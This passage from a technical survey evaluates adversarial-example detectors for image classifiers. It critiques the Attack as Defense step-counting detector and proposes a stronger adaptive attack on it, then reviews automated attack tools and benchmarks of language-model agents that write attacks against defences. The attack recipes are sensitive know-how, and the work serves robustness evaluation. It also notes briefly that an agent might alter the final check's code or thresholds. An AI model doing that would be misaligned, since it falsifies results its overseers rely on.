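The first figure comes from *Auto-ART* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that model as fifth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, so the best accuracy is probably somewhat higher. The second figure, which Tramèr used, is now old, so an evaluator should attack a current model at 4/255 before relying on that figure. The ImageNet range comes from *VanillaBench* (2026).

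A claim well above these figures is suspicious but not impossible. The implied classifier needs an extremely slow search for every input, and nobody has ruled out that so much computation could increase robustness. Tramèr doubts it, because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, but extending this to new images is difficult.

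Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that extra computation after seeing the input can make a defence strictly stronger. But their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns specially constructed tasks with many valid answers, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true for image classifiers.

The reduction also works in reverse, and the detector it produces closely resembles the attack-based ones. This detector uses a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2, and it rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. If an attacker moves a clean image x by up to ε and the classifier gets the result x′ wrong, the detector rejects x′. This is because the image halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is robust around x, so it labels the halfway image correctly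 and therefore differently from x′.

This detector has a perfect inner attack, and its guarantee covers only images on which the classifier was already robust. Like Counter-Attack, it would reject nearly every clean image with an ordinary classifier. The guarantee therefore can't apply to a step counter that accepts most clean images on such a classifier.

A detector's claimed robustness can be false even when it is no higher than what classifiers have achieved. Tramèr calculated that Roth and colleagues' results implied at least 66% robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, below the 79% that classifiers had reached at half that distance. A logit-matching attack nevertheless defeated their detector.

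Yu and colleagues' claim for CIFAR-10 would also have passed this check, although the line search later broke the detector. At a limit of 0.1, their detector caught 37.4% of examples from an attack that nearly always fooled the classifier. The defence was therefore robust on at most about 37% of images, less than the 44% accuracy of the best classifier Tramèr lists at half the distance. On ImageNet, Tramèr put the claimed robustness at 7% or more, compared with 5% for a classifier, which gives little reason for suspicion.

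### Fixed and random detectors

Even a detector that almost never misses may not stop an attacker who has a copy of it. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) considers a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of adversarial examples. The attacker makes a few thousand unrelated examples, tests them offline, and submits only those the copy accepts. If the misses are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success with 1,000 examples and a 95% chance with 3,000.

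This attacker doesn't care which image gets through. Someone who needs a particular image accepted may have much less success, because repeated attempts on the same image are likely to fail for the same reason. Averaging the detection rate over images hides this difference, so an evaluator should state which attacker the defence is meant to stop.

Fisher and colleagues propose choosing the detector at random for each input, from a bank too large for the attacker to beat as a whole. Each detector, which they call a fingerprint, averages the activations of a small random set of neurons. With 20 fingerprints per input, they detected between 93.6% and 99.9% of attacks on ImageNet at false positive rates of 1% to 5%. But the attacks targeted only the classifier and stopped once it assigned 70% confidence to the wrong class. An attacker who knows the bank could also try to lower the average detection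 score across many fingerprints, but they didn't test this.

Randomness also lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly until the detector accepts it, as Lucas and colleagues point out. If a detector rejects an image 99% of the time, 100 submissions give a 63% chance that it accepts the image at least once. A detector without randomness that rejected the image once would reject it every time. Randomness therefore makes offline testing less useful to the attacker but repeated submission more useful. Which effect matters more depends on whether the defender limits attempts or blocks previously rejected images.

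The random parts of a defence may add little to its strength. Lucas and colleagues compared three randomised defences with versions that reused fixed random draws. For two of them, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust. The third, the purifier DiffPure, kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two fixed patterns. They recommend that developers of randomised defences also evaluate a fixed version.

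To check whether randomness is why an attack on a step counter fails, the evaluator can fix the noise and the inner attack's target class. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the random draws and see when the success rate falls.

### What to report

Readers need to know the threshold and the attack settings to judge an attack's result. The developer should set the threshold on clean images not used for training or the final test, and keep it the same for every attack. The number of clean images matters because a 5% false positive rate on 200 images depends on only ten rejections. Readers can compare detectors with different thresholds using joint success at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, the ROC curve, and the classifier's clean accuracy.

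The report should also state the distance measure and limit, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the attack was targeted. For a targeted attack, it should explain how the evaluator chose the target class, because trying all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 is a much stronger attack than trying one at random.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 41 to 90, the defence fails on 90% of images, even though each attack succeeds on only 50%. The same rule applies to runs with different weights, losses or restarts.

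The reported computing effort should include the number of steps and restarts, and how many times the attack ran the real detector. For a step counter, readers also need the inner attack's loss, step size and distance limit, whether it uses the sign of the gradient, its cap on steps, and how the detector classifies images that reach the cap. Changing any of these can change K.

If the detector is randomized, the report should state how often it accepts each final image when rerun with new random draws. An image that passes once in 20 tries is a success for an attacker with unlimited submissions, but not for one with a single attempt.

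Success rates measured on small test sets need error margins. With 100 images, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, and an attack that fails on all 100 could still have a true success rate of 3%.

The code and trained models should also be public, so that others can run a stronger attack without rebuilding the defence. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers who re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long reimplementing them as evaluating their security.

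## Assessing one published claim, that of Attack as Defense

Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector of Yu and colleagues, but nobody seems to have published a similar attack on A2D, which rejects images whose class an inner attack can change in few steps. The evidence that A2D withstands informed attackers comes from its developers, Zhao and colleagues. The abstract of their 2021 paper calls it effective against carefully designed adaptive attacks, citing an attack success rate that drops to 0% on CIFAR-10. The abstract of the 2024 journal version repeats that figure. Neither abstract mentions that the classifier in this test was adversarially trained, or that the 0% comes from the weakest setting of the attack.

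### The attack the developers ruled out

The most direct way to evade A2D is to put the step count K into the attack's loss. Zhao and colleagues write this as

J′(x) = J(x) + β · max(C − K(x), 0)

where J is the original loss and β sets the weight of the penalty. C is the count the attacker wants, such as the average for clean images or the detector's threshold. The objective is sensible, because the penalty disappears as soon as the image takes enough steps.

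The 2021 paper called this attack "infeasible if not impossible" for two reasons. Gradient methods can't minimise the loss because K is not differentiable, and gradient-free methods take too much computation because they have to run an inner attack at every iteration. In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues dropped "if not impossible" but still called the attack infeasible and didn't test it. The first reason rules out only attacks that differentiate K. An attacker can raise the logit margin instead.

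Attack as Defense reports measurements that we can use to check the second reason. The next table gives the average number of queries that A2D's BIM attack made to the classifier, with one query per step. The last column gives the most queries that 20 runs of the detector could make.

| Dataset | Adversarial | Clean | Threshold | Time per step | 20 capped runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 2.1 ms | 2,440 steps, 5 seconds |
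| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 16 ms | 700 steps, 11 seconds |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 18 ms | 40 steps, 0.7 seconds |

The runs take this little compute because the inner attack can stop at the threshold. An image that has kept its class until then will pass regardless of any later steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same cap to save the defender time, and note that it changes neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate.

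An attack can follow the classifier's gradient and run the detector only occasionally. Checking every fifth image of a 100-step attack, for example, takes 20 detector runs. The objection that the detector takes too long to run doesn't apply to such an attack. It is reasonable for a pure query attack, which would take almost 16 hours per CIFAR-10 image if it needed 100,000 runs.

Using all four inner attacks makes checking an image slower, but not slow enough to support the argument. The voting version rejects an image if at least two of the four detectors do, so an attacker has to get past three. The attacker can skip the decision-based detector, which is by far the slowest, and aim to pass the other three. With the CIFAR-10 thresholds from the same comparison, checking those three takes at most 2.1 seconds, or 41 seconds for 20 checks.

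An attacker who doesn't care which image gets through needs even less effort. A2D with BIM draws no random numbers, so the attacker can use the offline testing that Fisher and colleagues describe. The detector missed 7% of ordinary adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, so an attacker would find one that passes in about 14 tries on average, which takes roughly 200 inner steps, or three seconds.

### What they tested instead

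Zhao and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack with the confidence parameter κ between 0 and 20. This is a reasonable adaptive attack, because a larger κ raises K. A2D used BIM as its inner attack, with the Z-score rule.

Attack as Defense reports two tests, each with a second defence added. The MNIST test added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and rejected images that differed too much from their reconstructions. The attack could change an image by an L2 distance of up to 8.4, the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 0.3. The CIFAR-10 test used an adversarially trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues and an L2 limit of 1.6. The table gives the attack's success rates.

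| Defence | κ = 0 | κ = 10 | κ = 15 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, autoencoder | 21% | – | – | 0% |
| MNIST, A2D | 0% | 0% | 0% | About 3% |
| MNIST, A2D and autoencoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 72% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and A2D | 0% | At most 3% | 0% | 0% |

There is no row for A2D on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, because Zhao and colleagues didn't report that test.

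On MNIST, A2D alone stopped every attack up to κ = 15, and the autoencoder was needed only for the last 3% at κ = 20. But the attack had no term for the autoencoder, so the combined result comes from an attack that was oblivious to half of the defence. The reconstruction error is differentiable, and an informed attacker would try to keep it low. The journal version cites a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner reported that MagNet, the defence that supplied the autoencoder, is not robust.

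On CIFAR-10, A2D and adversarial training stopped different images. A2D caught the shallow ones, which reduced the success rate from 72% to 0% at κ = 0, the result given in the abstracts. At κ = 0 the attack is in effect oblivious, and Carlini and Wagner expect any defence to handle such an attack easily. At κ = 15 and above, adversarial training alone kept the attack from succeeding within the limit, so there were no successful attacks left for A2D to catch. The test challenged both defences only between those values, where the success rate was at most 3%.

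Even the 3% may be too low. It is the highest rate for any single κ, and trying several values on each image could only raise it. A fixed κ also uses the perturbation budget of 1.6 badly. When an image reaches a margin of 10 at a distance of 1.2, the attack doesn't use the remaining 0.4 to increase the margin. The attack also fails on any image that needs a distance of 1.7 to reach a margin of 10, even though a margin of 9 might have been reachable within the budget and passed the detector.

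Zhao and colleagues remark that many defences make an adversarially trained classifier less robust, whereas A2D made theirs more robust. This is only weak evidence for A2D, because adding a detector to an unchanged classifier can't increase the number of successful attacks. The drawback of such a detector is that it rejects some clean images, and they don't report the false positive rate for either adaptive test.

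### How close the attack came to the threshold

A smaller experiment suggests that A2D would do much worse on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Before the main tests, Zhao and colleagues attacked classifiers trained without adversarial training, using 100 images from each dataset at five values of κ, and measured the average K and L2 distance.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 | κ = 6 | κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
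| MNIST, steps | 1.01 | 10.36 | 20.28 | 31.29 | 42.59 |
| MNIST, distance | 1.71 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-10, steps | 1.37 | 8.53 | 17.29 | 24.47 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, distance | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

At κ = 8, the average CIFAR-10 count was 34.4 steps, just below the threshold of 35 in the cost comparison. The distance was 0.99, well below the limit of 1.6 that Attack as Defense used later. If both trends continued, κ = 15 would give about 64 steps at a distance of about 1.55. Clean images took 65 steps on average, so the counts would no longer separate adversarial images from clean ones.

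The comparison is only rough because the threshold and these counts probably come from different networks. An average near the threshold also doesn't show how many individual images pass.

The threshold of 35 also makes the detector look better than it should. Zhao and colleagues chose it to match the 74% clean accuracy of an older detector, so A2D may have rejected up to 26% of clean images. A lower false positive rate requires a lower threshold, which is easier to evade. If the clean counts follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed positive numbers, a 5% false positive rate would put the threshold at about 18 steps, just above the average count of 17.3 at κ = 4.

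Judging by the MNIST counts, the main test seems to have stopped too early. K rose by about 5 or 6 steps for each unit of κ, so it would be between 105 and 110 at κ = 20. The MNIST threshold in the cost comparison was 122. If the network in the adaptive test was similar, the average image would reach the threshold at a κ of about 22 or 23, and the share getting past A2D, which was 3% at κ = 20, may have been about to rise steeply.

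The attacker also had plenty of budget left. In the 2021 paper's example of a 4 changed into a 0, the L2 distance at κ = 20 was 3.87, less than half of the permitted 8.4. Raising κ to 30 would have been an easy way to test whether A2D kept working.

### What A2D may cost an attacker

Zhao and colleagues have a good argument that evading A2D takes larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, raising the average attack step count from 1.4 to 34 multiplied the L2 distance by 2.4. That increase would matter to an attacker who needs the smallest possible change or has to get past a human looking at the image.

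The argument is strongest for adversarially trained classifiers, where even a shallow adversarial example uses much of the budget. An example in the 2021 paper is an image of an airplane that the attack turned into a cat. The L2 distance was 0.31 on an undefended classifier, 1.39 with adversarial training, and 2.13 with both adversarial training and A2D. The last image exceeds the limit of 1.6, and the outline of a cat is visible in it.

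In that example, A2D forced the attacker to move the image 53% farther. If the same ratio held for other images, adding A2D at a limit of 1.6 would protect the classifier about as well as reducing the limit to 1.04. That would be a useful gain, but one image isn't enough to show that the ratio holds generally, and 2.13 is only the distance this attack needed. A better attack might have found a closer image that A2D accepts.

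On an undefended classifier, the extra distance matters much less. Multiplying 0.41 by 2.4 still leaves the attacker far below 1.6.

### Independent use of A2D

There appears to be no independent adaptive evaluation of A2D. The closest is an experiment in which Morimoto and colleagues combined their relabelling method with A2D. They made their adversarial examples with standard attacks at default settings and weren't trying to evade the detector.

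Their results do support the idea behind A2D for oblivious attacks. In untargeted tests with three datasets, seven attacks and three kinds of re-attack, the second attack returned at least 91% of adversarial images to their original class in every combination. This provides little evidence about images that an attacker has deliberately moved deeper.

A2D's oblivious tests may also have favoured shallow images. For one set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, Zhao and colleagues used attack code from an earlier detection paper, which included two versions of BIM. They chose "bim-a", which keeps the first misclassified image. The other version runs all its steps, so it usually produces deeper images. Testing A2D on that version would take little work and would show how the detector handles deep images that were not made to evade it.

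### The missing experiment

The main gap is a test of A2D alone on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with an attack that uses the whole perturbation budget to go as deep as possible. It could run as follows:

1. **Set the threshold.** Run A2D's inner attack on held-out clean images and choose thresholds that give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Do this separately for each classifier, because K depends on the scale of the logits.
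2. **Maximise the margin.** For each wrong class t, use PGD to maximise Z(x′)_t − maxⱼ≠t Z(x′)ⱼ within a fixed limit. An L2 limit of 1.6 would match the original test, and an L∞ limit of 8/255 would allow comparison with other detectors. There should be no term that rewards a smaller change and no ceiling on the margin.
3. **Run the real detector.** Check the final image and several earlier ones, stopping the inner attack at the threshold. Under the Z-score rule there is no upper limit on K, so the deepest image is usually the best candidate.
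4. **Count joint success.** An original image counts as broken if any class, restart or saved step yields a joint success.

Yun and colleagues offer a good model for reporting the result, because they define separate measures for fooling the classifier, evading the detector, and doing both. For A2D, these measures would distinguish attacks that fail to fool the classifier from those that fail to raise K.

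The same attack should then run on the adversarially trained classifier, with and without A2D. The difference in attack success at the same limit would measure the protection A2D adds. The evaluation should also report how many clean images A2D rejects. For the MNIST combination, the attack's loss also needs a penalty on the autoencoder's reconstruction error when that error exceeds the threshold. A fair comparison with other detectors would attack each one through its own score, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do, and set the same false positive rate for all of them.

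If the attack fools the ordinary classifier on nearly every image and A2D accepts most of the attacked images, A2D by itself offers little protection at that limit. If A2D still rejects most of them despite their high margins, the margin is a poor surrogate for K on this network, and the evaluator should instead raise M_T, the lowest margin during the first T inner steps. With T = 35, this would take about half a second per outer step on Zhao and colleagues' hardware.

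ImageNet is also worth testing, because the adaptive experiments did not include it and its BIM threshold of two steps looks easy to pass.

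## How much of the evaluation can be automated

People designed the strongest attacks described so far by studying one defence at a time, which is slow and takes expertise. Researchers have tried to reduce this work with fixed sets of attacks, automatic searches over attack components and, most recently, language models that read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

### Fixed attack suites

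Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the best-known fixed suite, from four attacks that need no tuning:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit. APGD halves it when fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss.** It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that gives the image one of those nine labels.
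- **Square Attack.** This is a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Combining several attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. One model kept 89% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against another attack in the suite. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

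AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to detectors because it counts an image as broken as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If the first attack finds a version of an image that fools the classifier but that the detector would reject, AutoAttack doesn't run the other three on that image.

An evaluator can change the success test to require fooling both the classifier and the detector, but the attack losses still ignore the detector. Against the detector of Yu and colleagues, cross-entropy tends to push images too far past the decision boundary, while FAB leaves them too close to it. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on randomised defences because small variations in the classifier can undo the changes FAB makes to an image.

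In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) present a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack and excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input. They say that such defences need time-consuming attacks tailored to each case. The detector of Yu and colleagues has all three features.

AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The k-Winners-Take-All defence triggered this warning. AutoAttack left that defence with 18.5% accuracy, and running Square Attack with 30 random restarts cut this to 7.4%.

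### The 2020 argument against automation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate a defence comprehensively, and that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. They noted that AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same defences. AutoAttack was only partly successful against two of them, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with their own attacks. One of the two appears to be k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy their attack reduced to almost zero.

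Four defences are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't always favour the hand-made attack. On the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, AutoAttack left 26.3% accuracy and Tramèr and colleagues left 32%, although the two groups may have tested different variants. The comparison shows that AutoAttack can miss serious weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that adapt to the defence.

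They also argue more generally that someone can always build a weak defence that stops a given attack. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite of attacks, because developers can design around it, even unintentionally. But an evaluator normally sees the defence before choosing the attack, and an automated tool could also select attacks based on the defence. The argument also applies to any one person's repertoire of attacks. The developers of the thirteen defences, for example, attacked their own defences and failed to break them.

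### Searching over attack components

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A³, a tool that searches for a good combination of the parts that many adaptive attacks share. It chooses among eight attack algorithms and their settings, five basic losses with several variants, and two ways of making the network easier to attack. One removes a layer, and the other uses BPDA with one of three stand-ins.

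A³'s search first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, using APGD to compare the options. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. A³ runs this search three times, each time on the images that the previous attacks failed to break.

On 10 of 24 models, A³ broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more images than AutoAttack. On the rest it did about as well, usually in half the time. One reason searching can help is that the best stand-in for BPDA depends on the defense. For thermometer encoding, a 50-step attack left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function but 3.7% with a small network trained to imitate the encoding. For image compression, the identity function worked best.

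Three of the 24 defences were detectors. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | L∞ limit | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that reads the classifier's activations | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| Test that rejects low-confidence answers | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |

On the low-confidence test, the best hand-made attack left 31.6%. A³ beat that when it could combine eight attacks instead of three, leaving 26.87%. AutoAttack would have made the same detector look strong.

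The result for Yu and colleagues' detector is harder to interpret. A³ chose PGD with a loss that only lowers the true class's logit. Yao and colleagues explain that this relatively weak attack got past the detector because it didn't make the classifier overconfident. So A³ found images with step counts the detector accepted, even though no component of its search represented the step count.

The comparison between this 3.07% and the line search's 0% is uneven, because the line search had an L∞ limit of 0.1, about three times as large. Surprisingly, AutoAttack left only 6.25% even though it ignores the detector, while the developers' adaptive attacks had been much less successful even at the larger limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks and only one has to succeed on each image, which could explain part of the difference.

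A³'s accuracy formula could also contribute. It divides the number of successful attacks by the number of images the detector accepts, not the number attacked. Suppose the detector accepts 10 of 100 altered images and the classifier gets 9 of those wrong. Dividing by the accepted images gives a 90% success rate, and so an accuracy of 10%, although joint success is only 9%. The formula reduces this problem by counting an image as accepted if the detector accepts any version of it within the limit, but no evaluation can check every version. The 3.07% therefore doesn't establish a joint success rate of about 97%.

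### What the search would need for a step count

A³ already includes logit matching, which could give an image a natural margin. To cover step-counting detectors properly, it would need several additions:

- **A suitable stand-in.** BPDA's three options in A³ are the identity and two kinds of convolution, none of which can replace a step counter. The search would need the logit margin or M_T as an option.
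- **A loss with a middle range.** The basic losses mostly push in one direction, so the search would also need the range penalty on the margin.
- **The line search.** The tool should be able to apply it to the result of any attack.
- **A better way to compare failures.** When attacks succeed equally often on a small sample, A³ ranks them by the classifier's cross-entropy loss. If the detector rejects everything, this doesn't show which attack came closest to passing. The distance from each detector threshold would be more useful.

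The time limit would also have to rise. A³ allowed each attack between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image and gave any attack that exceeded its limit the worst possible score. Yu and colleagues' detector takes about 1.3 seconds per run on ImageNet, so 3 seconds is enough for only two runs, while a binary search may need 14. A³ would therefore give the line search the worst score even if it would have worked with more time.

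A short time limit can make a defense look stronger than it is, even when the defense has no detector. On an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, A³ reduced accuracy to 63.6% with the usual limit and to 17.7% when each attack could take 30 seconds. The stronger attack took 38 hours to run on the test set, compared with 100 minutes for the weaker one.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automates the choice of attacks, but it builds its combinations from AutoAttack's components. The method would need similar additions to evaluate a detector that counts attack steps.

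### Agents that write the attack

A search like A³ can only combine parts that someone has supplied. A language-model agent can read the defence's code, write a new attack, run it and revise it after seeing the result. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 paper that argued against automation.

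The benchmark started from more than 600,000 research papers, which automatic filters narrowed to 1,652 that might describe defences. From these, 211 varied defences with public code were selected, but most attempts to run them failed, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The final benchmark therefore covers only defences whose code still works, with 51 implementations from 46 papers.

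The agent receives the source code, a working version of the defence, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It has to return 1,000 altered images within the limit, which is an L∞ distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The score is the defence's accuracy on those images, and the defence counts as broken if this falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent can use any method, and no one has to judge its reasoning to check the result.

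For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 published defences that were rewritten for a Google course on evaluating robustness to make them easy to analyse. The next table gives the share of defences that agents broke, as reported in the first version of the paper (March 2025) and in the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (July 2025).

| Agent | Published | Simplified code | Real research code |
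|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

These scores are well over a year old, and there appear to be no published scores for 2026 models. The best result on real code rose from 21% to 37% in four months, although the second figure combines several agents. Current agents probably do considerably better.

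Messy code explains much of the gap between the two sets. No agent in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. But the sets don't contain the same defences, so some of the gap may come from the defences themselves.

The threshold for a break also makes 100% an unrealistic target. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, has a clean accuracy of about 85%, so an attack would have to reduce accuracy to below 43% to count as a break. AutoAttack, the standard suite, reduced it to 53%, and the best agent in the March version reduced it to 57%. The agent's result counts as a failure even though it was within about four points of AutoAttack's. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's result with the best known attack on the same defence, as well as counting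 breaks.

### Where agents got stuck

Carlini and colleagues had each agent work through four tasks: get the defence running on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with one gradient step, and then attack it with many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. When the work wasn't divided into these tasks, none of the three models they tried broke any defence, even in eight attempts.

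When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth version. In one case, the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. An evaluator who checked only that the gradient was non-zero would have missed the mistake.

The four tasks suit many defences, but the second, making the whole defence differentiable, is a poor instruction when the detector counts attack steps. The line search doesn't differentiate the detector, so an agent told to do this first could spend all its effort on it unnecessarily.

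The benchmark includes detectors, among them the one by Yu and colleagues, which the agents in the March version didn't break. A break required lowering accuracy from 49.1% to below about 24.6%, and the only agent that lowered it at all reached 36.4%. The agents did break two other defences that use detection, reducing accuracy to 0.1% on MagNet and zero on BAARD. They made no progress on Honeypot, although orthogonal PGD had already broken it.

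The score is less informative for detectors than for classifiers. The starting accuracy of 49.1% is unusually low, perhaps because rejected clean images count as errors. If so, an agent could lower the accuracy by producing images that the detector rejects instead of images that evade it. Measuring joint success at a fixed false positive rate would avoid this ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings, so the result doesn't establish how strong the original detector is.

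A later success on this detector also wouldn't show that an agent can devise such an attack unaided, because the line search has been public since 2020 and a model may have seen it in training. In the March tests, giving agents the published attack on a defence didn't significantly improve their results, but a more capable agent might copy it. A2D would be a better test because it has no known published break.

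### Does this overturn the 2020 position?

The case against fixed attack suites still holds, and the low-confidence detector that AutoAttack left with 77.64% accuracy strengthens it. But people no longer have to design every adaptive attack by hand. A³ beat a hand-made attack on one detector by combining existing parts, and by mid-2025 agents had written successful attacks on more than a third of the real defences. Tramèr and colleagues objected to reusing attacks as templates, but their objection doesn't apply to an agent that studies each defence and designs an attack for it, which is what they recommended.

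In similar work on attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, and proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for testing defences. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a comprehensive evaluation of language-model defences should also include human attackers.

Neither automated tools nor human experts can guarantee a comprehensive evaluation of a defence. But a successful attack is easy to verify, whether a person or an automated agent designed it. The evaluator runs the original classifier and detector on the submitted images and measures how much they were changed. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the code or thresholds used for this final check.

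A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The agent may have misunderstood the code, chosen a bad surrogate or stopped too early, so its failure needs the same diagnostic checks as a person's. The evaluator should keep the agent's code and intermediate images for these checks. Repeated attempts are cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for the March agents, but ten attempts that all try to differentiate the step count provide little more evidence than the first.
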